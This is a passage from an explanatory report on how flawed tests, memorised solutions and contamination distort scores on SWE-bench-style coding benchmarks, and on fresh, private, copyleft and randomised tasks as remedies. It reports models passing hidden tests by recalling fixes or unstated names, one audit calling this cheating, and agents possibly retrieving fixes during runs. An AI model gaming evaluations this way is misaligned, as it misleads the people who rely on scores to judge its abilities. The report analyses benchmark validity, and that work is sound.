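| 60% | 0% | 25% | 60 + 10 = 70% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 54 + 16 = 70% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 70 + 0 = 70% |
| 80% | 15% | 10% | 68 + 2 = 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 25% | 67.5 + 2.5 = 70% |

An agent that solves 60% of the tasks and one that solves 90% can get the same score if the tests wrongly pass or fail their solutions at different rates. These rates can differ even when both agents face the same tests, because one agent may leave out edge cases more often or happen to choose the names and messages that the tests require.

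The studies by Yu, Cao and colleagues and by Aggarwal and Hu include some of the same submissions to Verified, so both corrections can be applied to real agents. The last column below subtracts the patches that the stronger tests rejected and adds those that the relaxed tests accepted.

| Submission | Original tests | Stronger tests | Relaxed tests | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% | 71.2% |
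| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% | 69.2% |

The last column is only a rough calculation. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, some of the newly accepted ones may be wrong, and nobody has run the stronger tests on the newly accepted patches. The ranking of the agents is just as uncertain. Atlassian's agent ranks last of the five with the stronger tests and second with the relaxed ones. The agents' original scores differ by at most 2.4 points, far less than either correction.

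For the top 30 submissions, the stronger tests lower scores by 14.56 points on average, while the relaxed tests raise them by a median of 9 points. By these figures, weak tests have the larger effect and the published scores are too high. But if weak tests add only about 6 points, as Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for three older agents, strict tests could have the larger effect and the published scores could be too low. The existing studies don't settle whether Verified scores are too high or too low.

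Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, audited 30 random tasks from its own benchmark and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro to estimate how often their tests wrongly accept or reject patches. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had a language model judge whether the patches were correct. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

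Datacurve has a stake in this result, and 30 tasks is a small sample when one strict test can fail every correct patch for its task. The low rates for DeepSWE may still be compatible with what *Veritas* reports, because a test may ignore part of a fix without affecting scores if agents rarely get that part wrong.

The 24% rate for Pro can't hold for every agent. If the tests rejected 24% of correct patches, even an agent that solved every task would score only 76%, yet OpenAI reports that the best models reached 80.3% on the public tasks. The 30 tasks may have been unusually strict. Or the strongest models may pass strict tests more often than others because they have found or remembered details that the specification omits.

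## How much does memory raise scores, and why most on underspecified tasks?

Memory makes a model's score too high only if the model would have failed some tasks without it. A model can have seen the tasks in training, or be able to recall them when asked, without scoring any higher as a result. People often confuse these two weaker claims with the claim that memory raised the score.

Anthropic gives an example from outside coding in its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered 100 items so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so there is no sign that training on the original answers raised its score.

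Recall can also leave a score unchanged. The same report describes a SWE-bench run in which Mythos Preview worked out and tested a solution, then submitted a patch with the exact helper functions of the reference patch. Recall did not affect the grade if the model's own solution would have passed, but it may have made the difference between failing and passing if the hidden tests call those helper functions by name.

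The quantity of interest is therefore a difference:

effect of memory = (pass rate with memory) − (pass rate of the same model without it)

Nobody can observe the second rate directly, because we can't cleanly remove one task from a trained model. Researchers have tried to estimate the effect of memory by disguising the repository so that the model doesn't recognise it, and by excluding tasks the model seems to remember.

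### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues, whose recall experiment found signs of memory in most Verified tasks, built a program called SchrodingerRepo that changes how a task looks but not what it asks. It makes four kinds of change:

- A language model rewrites the issue in different words and a different order. A second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reads the result.
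- The program replaces the names of the project's own files, classes, functions and variables. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so Django's class QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
- It shuffles the functions and classes within a file, except where Python needs one definition to come before another.
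- An agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug.

A translator replaces the names in everything the agent reads, including the issue, and restores the originals in every command the agent sends, so the code on disk keeps its original names. The shuffling and rewriting, however, change the code on disk. Chen and colleagues limited both to the files or passages that the reference patch changes, because treating whole repositories would have cost too much.

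To check that the tasks stayed the same, reviewers compared the original and disguised versions of 100 randomly chosen tasks for each kind of change. For the shuffled and rewritten code, the researchers also ran the benchmark's tests and kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which suggests the bug was still there and nothing else had broken. But tests that accept wrong patches can also miss small differences between the original and rewritten code.

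Four models attempted the tasks with the same simple scaffold. Each disguised score is an average over three versions of every task, each made with different random choices. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. For those tasks, it attempted only the originals and the versions with all four changes.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | Code shuffled | Code rewritten | All four changes | Fall in points |
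|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% | 14.4 |

New names lowered scores the most. For DeepSeek, they alone lowered the score as much as all four changes together. Rewording the issue didn't change the scores of two of the models, but this is weak evidence against memory, because a model that has memorised a bug well should recognise a paraphrase of it.

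Gemini's fall of 14.4 points covers only 300 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Even if its score on the other 200 had not changed, the fall over all 500 would be about 8.6 points. The 14.4-point fall fits the idea that a disguise hurts most where a model remembers most, but it could also reflect differences between Gemini and the other three models. Running Gemini on the remaining 200 tasks would have tested the idea directly.

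With all four changes, the agents also took between 62% and 116% more actions per task. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, Chen and colleagues found that more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding the relevant code, and the rest went into editing and testing.

In the task django-11999, for example, the display method that Django automatically creates for certain fields overwrites a method of the same name that the programmer has written. In the original repository, the agent searched Django's model code for the method name and found the right file at once. In the disguised repository, that file was in a folder called storage_engine/object_models/entries, and the agent listed folders, searched the tests and built a small reproduction of the bug before it was sure it had the right file. It submitted the same patch but took 217 actions, close to the limit of 250, instead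 of 37.

In this example, the agent could no longer use its knowledge of where things are in Django, which any maintainer would also have. The drop in scores therefore includes the loss of legitimate familiarity with a project, so it overestimates how much remembered fixes raise scores. It could also be an underestimate, because disguising the code doesn't change the logic of a fix. A model that remembers that Django should check for an existing method can still apply that idea to renamed code.

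### Did the disguise make the tasks harder?

A disguise might lower scores simply by making code harder to read. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from the March 2026 release of SWE-rebench, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model could not have memorised the fixes, so any drop in score would have to come from added difficulty or lost familiarity with the projects. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve.

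The sample is too small to support that conclusion. On Verified, the disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or 24% of its successes. If the newer tasks suffered in the same proportion, the loss would be

0.24 × 17.27 ≈ 4.1 points,

which is four or five tasks. The standard error of the baseline score, a measure of how much it would vary with the choice of tasks, is

√(0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 0.036,

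or 3.6 points. A loss of 4.1 points could therefore easily go unnoticed. The control is better evidence against a loss of the full 11.2 points, which would have left only about seven solved tasks. But there is little reason to expect the same loss in points, since a disguise can only take away tasks that the model would otherwise have solved. Comparing the results task by task would have been more sensitive than comparing the two totals.

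The number of actions is more informative because it draws on all 110 tasks, not only the 19 successes. On the newer tasks, the disguise raised the average from 15.8 to 17.1 actions, an 8% increase, compared with 76% on Verified. This suggests that GPT-5.4-mini relied on familiarity much more in the Verified repositories.

Among the newer tasks, Chen and colleagues found that effort increased more on those from old and widely used projects. The model could not have known the fixes for these tasks, so it probably lost its knowledge of the projects themselves. The increase therefore does not show that the model relied on remembered fixes.

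Names also help readers who have never seen a project. "QuerySet" suggests a set of database results to any programmer, while "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting software, so a newcomer to Django would find the disguised version harder to follow. Large frameworks such as Django may also have more project-specific names than the projects behind the newer tasks. If so, changing the names would remove more of these clues.

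Chen and colleagues also tested the disguise on 144 questions about how three other Python projects work. Replacing the names lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.35 to 66.40 and DeepSeek's from 72.97 to 72.52. These questions have no patch to remember, so familiar or meaningful names help at least GPT-5.4-mini for reasons other than recalling a patch.

The translator may also make tasks with unstated names harder, even for a model with no memory of the fix. It turns disguised names back into real ones only if they have already come up during the run. Suppose the hidden tests call a new function whose name combines words the project already uses. An agent that has seen only the disguised words may build a different name from them, and the translator may not turn that name into the one the tests call.

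A better control would use new issues from the same 12 repositories, like those that Liang and colleagues collected for their file-naming test. The project and its names would be the same as in Verified, and only the chance that the model had memorised the fix would differ. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the falls of 6.0 to 14.4 points is due to remembered fixes, knowledge of the projects or the loss of helpful names.

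### Leaving out suspicious tasks

In its model releases, Anthropic instead leaves the tasks as they are, looks for signs of memory in the patches, and recalculates the scores without the suspicious tasks.

For Mythos Preview, a Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the solution. It looked for signs such as copied code where other approaches were possible, or an unusual comment that matched the original. It was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for long stretches of copied comment text.

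Anthropic checked every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older models it used for comparison. It removed a task for all the models if any model's attempt looked suspicious. It repeated the calculation across the whole range of probability cutoffs, because no single cutoff is clearly right.

At a cutoff of 0.7, which Anthropic chose to catch as many cases as possible, the method removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The last column of the table subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead to show the smallest lead consistent with this result.

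| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Smallest lead after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement over the older model, and adds that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. This is reasonable evidence where memory leaves a visible trace in the patch. But it only addresses the difference between the two models' scores, which can be accurate even if memory inflates both.

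Anthropic also says that removing tasks memorised by any model is conservative, meaning that it works against Mythos Preview. But if Opus 4.6 solved a task only because it remembered the fix, removing that task takes a success away from Opus 4.6, which can widen the gap between the two models.

Memory can raise a model's score even if excluding suspicious tasks leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a model passes 94% of 450 ordinary tasks and 94% of 50 suspicious ones. Its score is 94% with or without the suspicious tasks. But if those tasks are unusually hard and the model would have passed only 60% of them without memory, memory gave it 17 extra passes, or 3.4 points on the full benchmark.

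Anthropic's results provide weak evidence of this. As it relaxed the cutoff and put suspicious tasks back, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspicious tasks were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for the new one. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Mythos Preview could also simply be better at hard tasks.

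Later releases contain less detail. Anthropic says in a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds without the suspicious tasks, but gives no figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports 95% and 95.5% on Verified and refers readers to the Mythos Preview analysis for its screening. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer listed Verified in the title of its SWE-bench section.

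An outside test suggests the question still matters for these newer models. The security company Endor Labs ran Fable 5 on 200 tasks from its benchmark, which tests whether models write secure code. It confirmed what it calls cheating in 38 of them (19%), almost always because the model had memorised the original project's fix. The effect on the score is smaller if Fable 5 could have solved some of those 38 anyway.

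### When memory supplies the missing requirement

Memory adds most where a model would otherwise fail, and a model can fail either because a task is hard or because the tests require something the specification omits. Let c be the probability that an agent writes a correct fix, and g the probability that a correct fix also makes the choice the tests require. Leaving aside wrong patches that pass weak tests,

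chance of passing without memory = c × g.

On a sound task, every correct fix passes, so g is 1. An agent that writes a correct fix 80% of the time (c = 0.8) therefore passes 80% of the time, and memory can add at most 20 points. On an underspecified task where only 31% of correct fixes pass (g = 0.31), the same agent passes about 25% of the time, so memory can add up to about 75 points.

The agent can gain most of those points by remembering only the missing detail, such as a function name. That raises g to 1 and its chance of passing from 25% to 80%. On a sound task, remembering that name would add almost nothing. Better agents gain less from memory on hard but fair tasks, because c approaches 1, but their skill at writing correct fixes doesn't raise g.

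GPT-5.2 used such a detail on django-14725, where it recalled the unstated parameter name edit_only. The parameter lets a programmer build a form that can change existing records but not add new ones. In the reasoning OpenAI published, the model identified its copy of the code as a development version of Django 4.1, which might not have the parameter yet. It then decided to add the parameter, noting that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

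Many of GPT-5.2's steps here are good engineering. It compared versions, worked out what was missing and wrote the code itself. But an equally skilled agent that did not know the name could have added the same feature under a different name and failed.

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. It concludes that seeing tasks in training helps models pass underspecified tests. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so remembering them could have added at most 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI describes only django-14725 in detail and doesn't report how many of the others it traced to memory. It also doesn't compare pass rates for tasks that the model could and could not recall, which would be the most direct test of its conclusion.

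An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Take the 117 Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as having overly strict tests, and treat the other 383 as sound. Suppose that memory raises an agent's chance of passing from 25% to 90% on the first group and from 80% to 85% on the second. The extra passes are

117 × (0.90 − 0.25) ≈ 76 and 383 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 19.

If the agent has a useful memory of every task, its score rises from 67% to 86%. The underspecified tasks make up less than a quarter of the benchmark but account for four fifths of the gain. If the agent remembers only one task in five in each group, its score rises by about 4 points, and four fifths of that gain still comes from the underspecified tasks.

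Anthropic's screening could easily miss this kind of memory, because it looks for copied code and comments and not for a single remembered name.

Whatever the reason, recent models must pass many of the questionable tasks to get their published scores. At 95.5%, Mythos 5 solves about 477 of the 500 Verified tasks on average. Even if it solves all 383 that Aggarwal and Hu did not flag, it must also pass at least 94 of the 117 they flagged, or about 81%. The top 30 public submissions averaged 31% on those 117 tasks. OpenAI's February audit found 82 tasks with faults that it said made them extremely difficult or impossible. By the same calculation, Mythos 5 passes at least 73% of them.

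### Remembering or guessing?

These pass rates do not prove that Mythos 5 remembers the answers, because g can still be high on a flagged task if most programmers would make the choice the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu suggest this explanation for four flagged tasks that nearly all the top submissions passed.

A model can make the expected choice without having seen the fix. The surrounding code may show how the project words its errors or orders its lists. Other projects may have solved the same problem the same way. A model trained on years of Django code from before the base commit may also have learned how Django's developers tend to name things.

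Convention is unlikely to explain all the successes, because the agents behind the top 30 submissions often did not follow it. Most of their failed patches on the flagged tasks passed once Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, so many of these agents had probably fixed the problem but made a different choice from the original developer. If convention alone lets Mythos 5 pass at least 81% of these tasks, it must be much better at recognising conventions than those agents were. This is possible because newer models explore code more capably, but they may also have memorised more of their training data, and some may have looked up a fix during the run.

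The two explanations can be easier to tell apart when the required detail is arbitrary. Few programmers would come up with the string "0-0-0" that the tests for django-16667 require, so an agent that passes is more likely to have known it already. The name edit_only is easier to guess because it describes what the parameter does. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the name, but it might have chosen the same name without the memory.

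Aggarwal and Hu propose a more systematic test. Researchers would ask a model to supply the unstated details, first from the issue alone and then with access to the repository, and would compare models with different release dates. If a model needs the repository to supply a detail, it probably inferred that detail from the code. If the issue alone is enough, the model either remembers the detail or follows a convention common to many projects.

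To separate memory from habit, researchers could test a current model, without network access, on underspecified tasks drawn from fixes published after its training. Its pass rate would show how often it guesses the expected choice. If that rate were close to 81%, memory would explain little of the Verified results, and if it were closer to 31%, guessing would explain only a small part of them. Comparing models trained before and after a fix was published would work less well for most Verified tasks, because the earlier models are too old to be useful and the newer ones differ from them in skill as well as memory.

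## Can new, private or specially licensed tasks keep solutions out of training?

A fix written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, so some benchmark builders keep collecting new tasks. Others choose code whose license gives model developers a legal reason not to train on it, keep their tasks private, or write tasks that nobody has solved.

### New tasks from recent code

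SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live mine GitHub much as SWE-bench did, but they automate the manual steps so they can keep adding new tasks. The slowest step is building an environment in which an old version of a project installs and runs. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), which introduced SWE-bench-Live, notes that 68 experts needed about a year to produce an earlier benchmark's 1,632 tasks.

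SWE-rebench comes from the cloud company Nebius. For its first version, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (*SWE-rebench*, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories. They filtered these much as SWE-bench did, but also dropped any linked to several issues, which excludes tasks like sympy-18199. About 153,400 candidates remained.

A language model then read each project's installation files and wrote up to three recipes for setting it up. If a recipe failed, the model read the error messages and tried to correct it. This produced a working environment for at least one task in 31% of the repositories, so the benchmark favours projects that are easy to install. The team ran the tests before and after each fix and ended up with 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. It selected 294 of them for the benchmark and published the rest mainly for training agents.

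In SWE-bench-Live, an agent works inside a container until the project installs and its tests pass. Old projects often fail to install because they ask for the latest version of a library that has since changed. Zhang and colleagues solved this with a package server that offers only versions released before the task's base commit. Their first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. According to the project page, Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, the team decided in September 2025 to add 50 tasks a month, and it released tasks in other programming languages and for Windows in early 2026.

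### Comparing dates

SWE-rebench compares the date of the issue with the model's release date to decide whether the model could have seen a task. Its leaderboard highlights a score in red if any of the tasks are older than the release. This rule is strict because training ends some time before release. For example, GPT-5.4 has a version date of 5 March 2026, so its score on tasks from February counts as potentially contaminated, although those fixes had very little time to reach its training data.

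The training cutoff would be a more exact dividing line, but developers usually give only a month, and outsiders can't check whether every stage of training used only data from before then. When Microsoft added results for Claude 4.5 to SWE-bench-Live in December 2025, it warned that the model might have seen the solutions, because its cutoff was July 2025 and many of the tasks were older.

New tasks also don't stop agents from retrieving the fixes, which are already on GitHub when the test begins. SWE-rebench turns off web search in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked its runs by hand.

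### What scores on new tasks show

Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold with identical settings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live. It resolved 43.2% of the Verified tasks and 19.25% of the new Live tasks. They suggest that developers may have overfitted agents to SWE-bench by tuning them to its tasks or training them on its code.

The new tasks are also harder. Their reference patches change 103 lines on average, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench, and vague issues were not removed by human reviewers, as they were for Verified. Familiarity with the SWE-bench repositories seems to explain little of the gap. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from those repositories and 18.89% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

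They also tested memory more directly by splitting the new tasks by quarter. The resolve rate stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, with a slight dip at the end of 2024. Prathifkumar and colleagues put this model's training cutoff at November 2024. If the model had remembered many fixes from before that date, it should have done worse on the 2025 tasks, unless those happened to be easier. So it probably gained little from a fix merely being on GitHub before the cutoff. This conclusion doesn't extend to the Verified tasks, which people have copied and discussed for years.

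SWE-rebench provides a smaller hint of the same kind. Badertdinov and colleagues tested the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3. The later version scored 4.5 points higher on Verified but 0.6 points lower on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, as one would expect if some of the improvement on Verified came from exposure to it. However, the later version scored 2.6 points higher on the tasks from January 2025, so the pattern may not be reliable.

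Low scores on new tasks can also come from underspecification, because a model that has never seen the fix can't recall details missing from the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unsolvable from the issue alone.

They tried to screen for this by training a language model on the human reviews behind Verified. The model correctly judged whether an issue was clear in 79% of 413 test cases, but always choosing the more common answer would have scored 80%, because 329 of the cases belonged to the same class. It correctly judged whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer.

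### Why monthly scores are hard to compare

The table shows how the same models scored on SWE-rebench's tasks from January and February 2026. The January scores come from the news site AI-Radar (2026) and the leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026), which also supplies the February scores.

| Model or agent | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 13.6 |
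| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | 5.5 |

The models had not improved in the meantime, but the tasks were different and the team had changed the rules. It dropped a limit of 80 steps per task, removed the worked examples from the instructions, and added to some specifications the names of functions that the tests call. Claude Code runs in its own scaffold, so the first two changes probably did not affect it. Its score rose much less, which suggests that the new rules account for a good part of the other increases.

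Small sets also make scores imprecise. The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6's February score as 65.3% with an error of 0.66 points, but that figure covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The error from the choice of tasks is roughly

√(0.653 × 0.347 / 57) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The top 22 entries all lie within 8.5 points of each other. Comparisons within one month are somewhat safer than this suggests, because every model faces the same tasks.

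SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes a batch of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May. With twice as many tasks, the error falls to about 4.5 points, but the oldest tasks are a couple of months old when the scores appear. The latest update covers five programming languages. 0dev's *SWE-rebench benchmark releases multilingual update for software engineering tasks* reports that GLM-5.2 came first among the open-weight models tested, with 62.9%.

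Microsoft froze two subsets of SWE-bench-Live so that scores from different dates would remain comparable. The tasks in one of them, Lite, come from issues opened between October 2024 and March 2025, so they are no longer new to any current model.

Tasks can also stop working as they age. Users reported such failures to Microsoft, which now advises evaluators to run every reference patch three times before testing agents and to leave out the tasks that fail. Two teams that follow this advice at different times may score agents on different tasks.

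The main drawback of this approach is the upkeep. *LiveBench* (2024), a general benchmark that replaces a sixth of its questions at each update, warns that frequent updates require work and computing every month. For SWE-rebench, the computing is cheap. At the leaderboard's price of $1.12 per task, running Claude Opus 4.6 once on the 57 February tasks costs about $64. But older models must also attempt each new set to be comparable with newer ones, and SWE-rebench has dropped many of them, including GPT-5, from its updates.

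Published task sets can soon become training material. By June 2026, *swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) contained 860 tasks in ready-made containers, which a developer can use for reinforcement learning with little extra work. Each set therefore protects against exposure only in models trained before it was published.

### Copyleft licences

SWE-Bench Pro takes its public tasks from repositories under copyleft licences, such as the GPL (GNU General Public License), to make training on them legally unattractive. These licences let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same licence. Most of the code in SWE-bench has permissive licences, which require little more than a copyright notice.

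Deng and colleagues argue that the GPL creates a legal barrier to training. A company that trains on GPL code might face a claim that its model, or the code its model writes, falls under the same licence, so a cautious company would leave such code out.

Scale AI has made this argument with varying confidence. Its launch announcement for the benchmark says "We use code that models haven't been trained on". Its leaderboard calls the licence a "legal deterrent", and a member of the team has described it as a best attempt for a set that has to be public. The weaker versions are easier to defend, because the GPL sets conditions for distributing code and doesn't mention training. A company whose lawyers consider training lawful therefore has no reason to exclude GPL code, and outsiders can't tell which companies exclude it.

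The licence also can't stop other people from copying the code. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, found text from the reference patches of 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%) in repositories other than the original, including forks, course projects and collections for testing agents. For about three quarters of the tasks, the fix is in the current main version of the project, so any program that downloads the project also downloads the fix.

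These figures show that copies of the solutions are available, not that models were trained on them. The audit had no dates for the copies, so some may be newer than the models being tested, and some may have been made only because the benchmark exists. It found stronger evidence, a direct match with an index of code from training collections, for just 12 tasks. It also lists 76 of the benchmark's source repositories as probable members of The Stack v2, but this number must be wrong or mislabelled, since the public tasks come from only 11 repositories.

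OpenAI's recall experiment and Anthropic's screening both suggest that models remember some Pro tasks, though OpenAI found much less recall on Pro than on Verified. This difference doesn't prove that the licences kept solutions out of training. Pro had been public for about five months when OpenAI reported its findings, while SWE-bench had been public for more than two years. Pro's patches are also longer, which makes them harder to reproduce. A fairer test would compare copyleft and permissive projects of similar age and popularity, for example by asking models to continue code from both.

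Limiting a benchmark to copyleft code costs its builders little money, but it excludes the many widely used projects, such as Django, that have permissive licences.

### Private tasks

Deng and colleagues divided Pro's 1,865 tasks into three sets, which protect the solutions to different degrees.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Where the solutions are | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
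| Public | 731 | 11, copyleft | On GitHub | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12, copyleft | On GitHub | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18, private | In company code | Scale AI |

The fixes in the held-out set are public, so they can enter a model's training data through the projects' code. Scale keeps secret which fixes it chose, how its writers described the tasks, and what any agent submitted. This prevents models from being trained on copies of the benchmark or on published runs.

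The commercial set uses private code from companies that Scale acquired, startups founded by its employees, and codebases it bought. Such code is expensive and hard to find, which may explain why this set is the smallest.

Every model in the original experiments did worse on the commercial tasks than on the public ones.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
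| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

In the launch announcement, Deng and colleagues interpreted this gap as a sign that models are less capable on novel problems. In their paper, they attributed it to the complexity of company code. Both may be right, and the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Even within the public set, results vary widely by repository. On some repositories, every model resolves less than 10% of tasks, while on others some models resolve more than 50%. Each set has so few repositories that a gap of five or eight points could simply reflect which ones Scale was able to get.

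Differences between models are a little more informative, since harder code should lower all their scores. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks and 2.9 points behind on the commercial ones, a gap of only eight tasks. Memory of the public code could have caused this reversal, but so could a different mix of programming languages.

The gap appears to have grown. In a summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Deng and colleagues report that the best models solve just under 45% of the public tasks and under 20% of the commercial ones. Readers would need to know that both scores came from the same models and settings before treating the gap as evidence of contamination. Settings matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% in the paper but is listed at 42.7% on Deng and colleagues' current public leaderboard, where most models have no cost limit and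 up to 250 turns.

The public and held-out sets would allow a better comparison, because Scale built both from the same kind of code. For any model,

public score − held-out score = difference in difficulty + gain from exposure to the public tasks.

A model trained before September 2025 can't have seen the published benchmark, so the gap between its scores on the published and held-out tasks is an estimate of how much the two sets differ in difficulty. The estimate is rough, because that difference can grow or shrink as models improve. If later models had clearly larger gaps, the likely reason would be that they had seen the published tasks in training. But Scale says it won't publish held-out results on its leaderboards, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

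Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks only because it had their specifications and tests. The private sets were built through the same process and probably have similar faults, so low scores on the commercial set may partly reflect tests that reject correct solutions. Readers have to trust Scale's own checks.

A private task also stops being completely private once someone uses it to test a model. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so the agent sends the task and much of the code to the company that developed the model. The evaluator then depends on the company's promise not to train on that data.

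### Newly written tasks

A new task invented for an existing project has no public fix and doesn't require private code. DeepSWE uses such tasks, so no earlier pull request contains its solutions. However, inventing tasks takes more labour, and SWE-rebench's automated pipeline produced almost 200 times as many. A new specification also isn't enough if the solution already exists, as E2E-SWE showed when models' programs overlapped with the original projects.

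*TensorBench*, by Yan and Kjolstad of Stanford (2026), goes further by having no reference patches. Its 199 tasks ask for additions or improvements to Scorch, an open-source program that speeds up calculations on large arrays of numbers. A typical task asks for a new mathematical operation and lists the cases that the agent should test. Language models generated the task descriptions, and the researchers inspected all 199. This took much less labour than writing each task and its solution by hand.

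The agent has to write its own tests for the new feature. A patch passes if it satisfies those tests and all of Scorch's existing tests, which compare results on random arrays with those of a trusted program. There is no original solution to remember or hidden function name to guess. The strongest agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, passed 64.8% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 22.1%.

This approach weakens the grading, because Scorch's existing tests check only that the patch has not broken old features, and only the agent's own tests check the new one. An agent that misunderstands the request can make the same mistake in its tests. Yan and Kjolstad say that a pass doesn't establish that the feature is complete, and they checked separately for empty or weakened tests. All the tasks come from one project, so the scores may not carry over to other kinds of software.

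Writing new tasks keeps their solutions out of training data only temporarily, unless the tasks stay private. Yan and Kjolstad have released the patches and records from their runs, and acknowledge that successful patches can enter later training data.

### Random values

A benchmark can also require a value that did not exist during training. Singh (2026) uses random values in *DreamBench-SWE*, which tests whether agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In one session, a reviewer might tell the agent that every export from a module must carry a random marker. In a later session, the agent has to add an export, and the hidden tests check for that exact marker, which is not in the new instructions or the container's files.

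The agent attempted 60 such tasks three times under each of several conditions. It passed 21 of 180 attempts without a memory system that carried notes between sessions, and 82, 83 and 97 of 180 with three different memory systems. The 21 passes show that some tasks don't fully depend on the marker. In an earlier version, Singh found that two of the ten task types poorly distinguished agents with notes from agents without them.

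The purpose there is to test notes from earlier sessions, but the same idea also works against solutions memorized in training. For the Django task whose tests require the parameter name edit_only, a benchmark could generate a new name for every run, state it in the specification and insert it into the tests. If the name were eight random letters, a model would have about one chance in 200 billion of guessing it. Remembering "edit_only" would not help, and the specification would now include the name that the tests require.

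A random name does not hide the rest of the fix. A model that remembers how Django implemented the feature can write the same code with the new name. The name must also be new for each run, because a later model can memorise one that was generated once and published with the task.

This method takes little work where a name or message can vary freely. It suits bug fixes less well. For example, the test for the kernS bug checks a mathematical result, which has no place for a random marker, although a builder could vary the formula.

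### Canary strings and passwords

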